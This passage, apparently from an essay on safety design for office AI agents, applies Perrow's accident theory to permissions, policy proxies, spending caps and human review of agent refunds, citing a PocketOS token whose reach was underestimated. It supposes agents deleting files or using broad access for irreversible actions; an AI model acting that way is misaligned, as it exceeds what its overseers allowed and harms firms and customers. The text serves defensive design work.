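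The software that enforces the policies is itself a common-mode connection. If every call passes through one proxy, a proxy crash stops all the agents at once, and an error in one tool's description affects every agent that uses the tool. The problem with added safety devices is milder here because the proxy can only block calls, but its failures may still leave important work undone.

### When are wide permissions acceptable?

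In much office work, narrow permissions may take more time in interruptions than they save by preventing accidents. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a week, and narrow permissions interrupt 4 per cent of them for ten minutes each. The interruptions take nearly seven hours a week, or about 350 hours a year. If narrow permissions also prevent one accident a year, they are worth having only if that accident would take up more than 350 hours of work. Restoring a deleted folder from a backup takes far less, so a firm could reasonably accept wide permissions on its shared files.

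This argument holds only if the harm has a reliable upper limit that doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. That limit could be a spending cap set by the bank, but not an instruction telling the agent to spend no more than $500.

When no such limit exists, Perrow's case for abandoning or redesigning dangerous systems applies, no matter how rare accidents are. In 2012 he still wanted owners to abandon dangerous systems that they cannot divide into modules, such as existing nuclear plants. Few office agents could cause a catastrophe on that scale, but a firm can apply the same reasoning by withholding combinations of permissions that could ruin the firm or irreversibly harm its customers.

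He also wrote that the people who run a system may be able to accept its dangers, but its users and bystanders have less reason to. By that standard, a firm may take chances with its own draft documents but should be much more careful with customers' medical records, because the customers would suffer from a leak and gain little from the agent.

Work can still get done when an agent has fewer permissions. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though they may be less efficient. Perrow's example is the Canadian CANDU reactor, which was reportedly safer and more forgiving than American designs but far less efficient. Similarly, an agent that prepares refunds for a person to send in one batch each afternoon is slower than one that pays at once, but the person can compare the whole batch with the current price list before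 sending any money.

A firm needs to know what each permission allows before it can decide which ones to withhold. PocketOS thought its token could only manage web addresses, so it would probably have classed the token as harmless. Until a firm has checked what a permission allows, it should assume that an agent could use it to do something irreversible.
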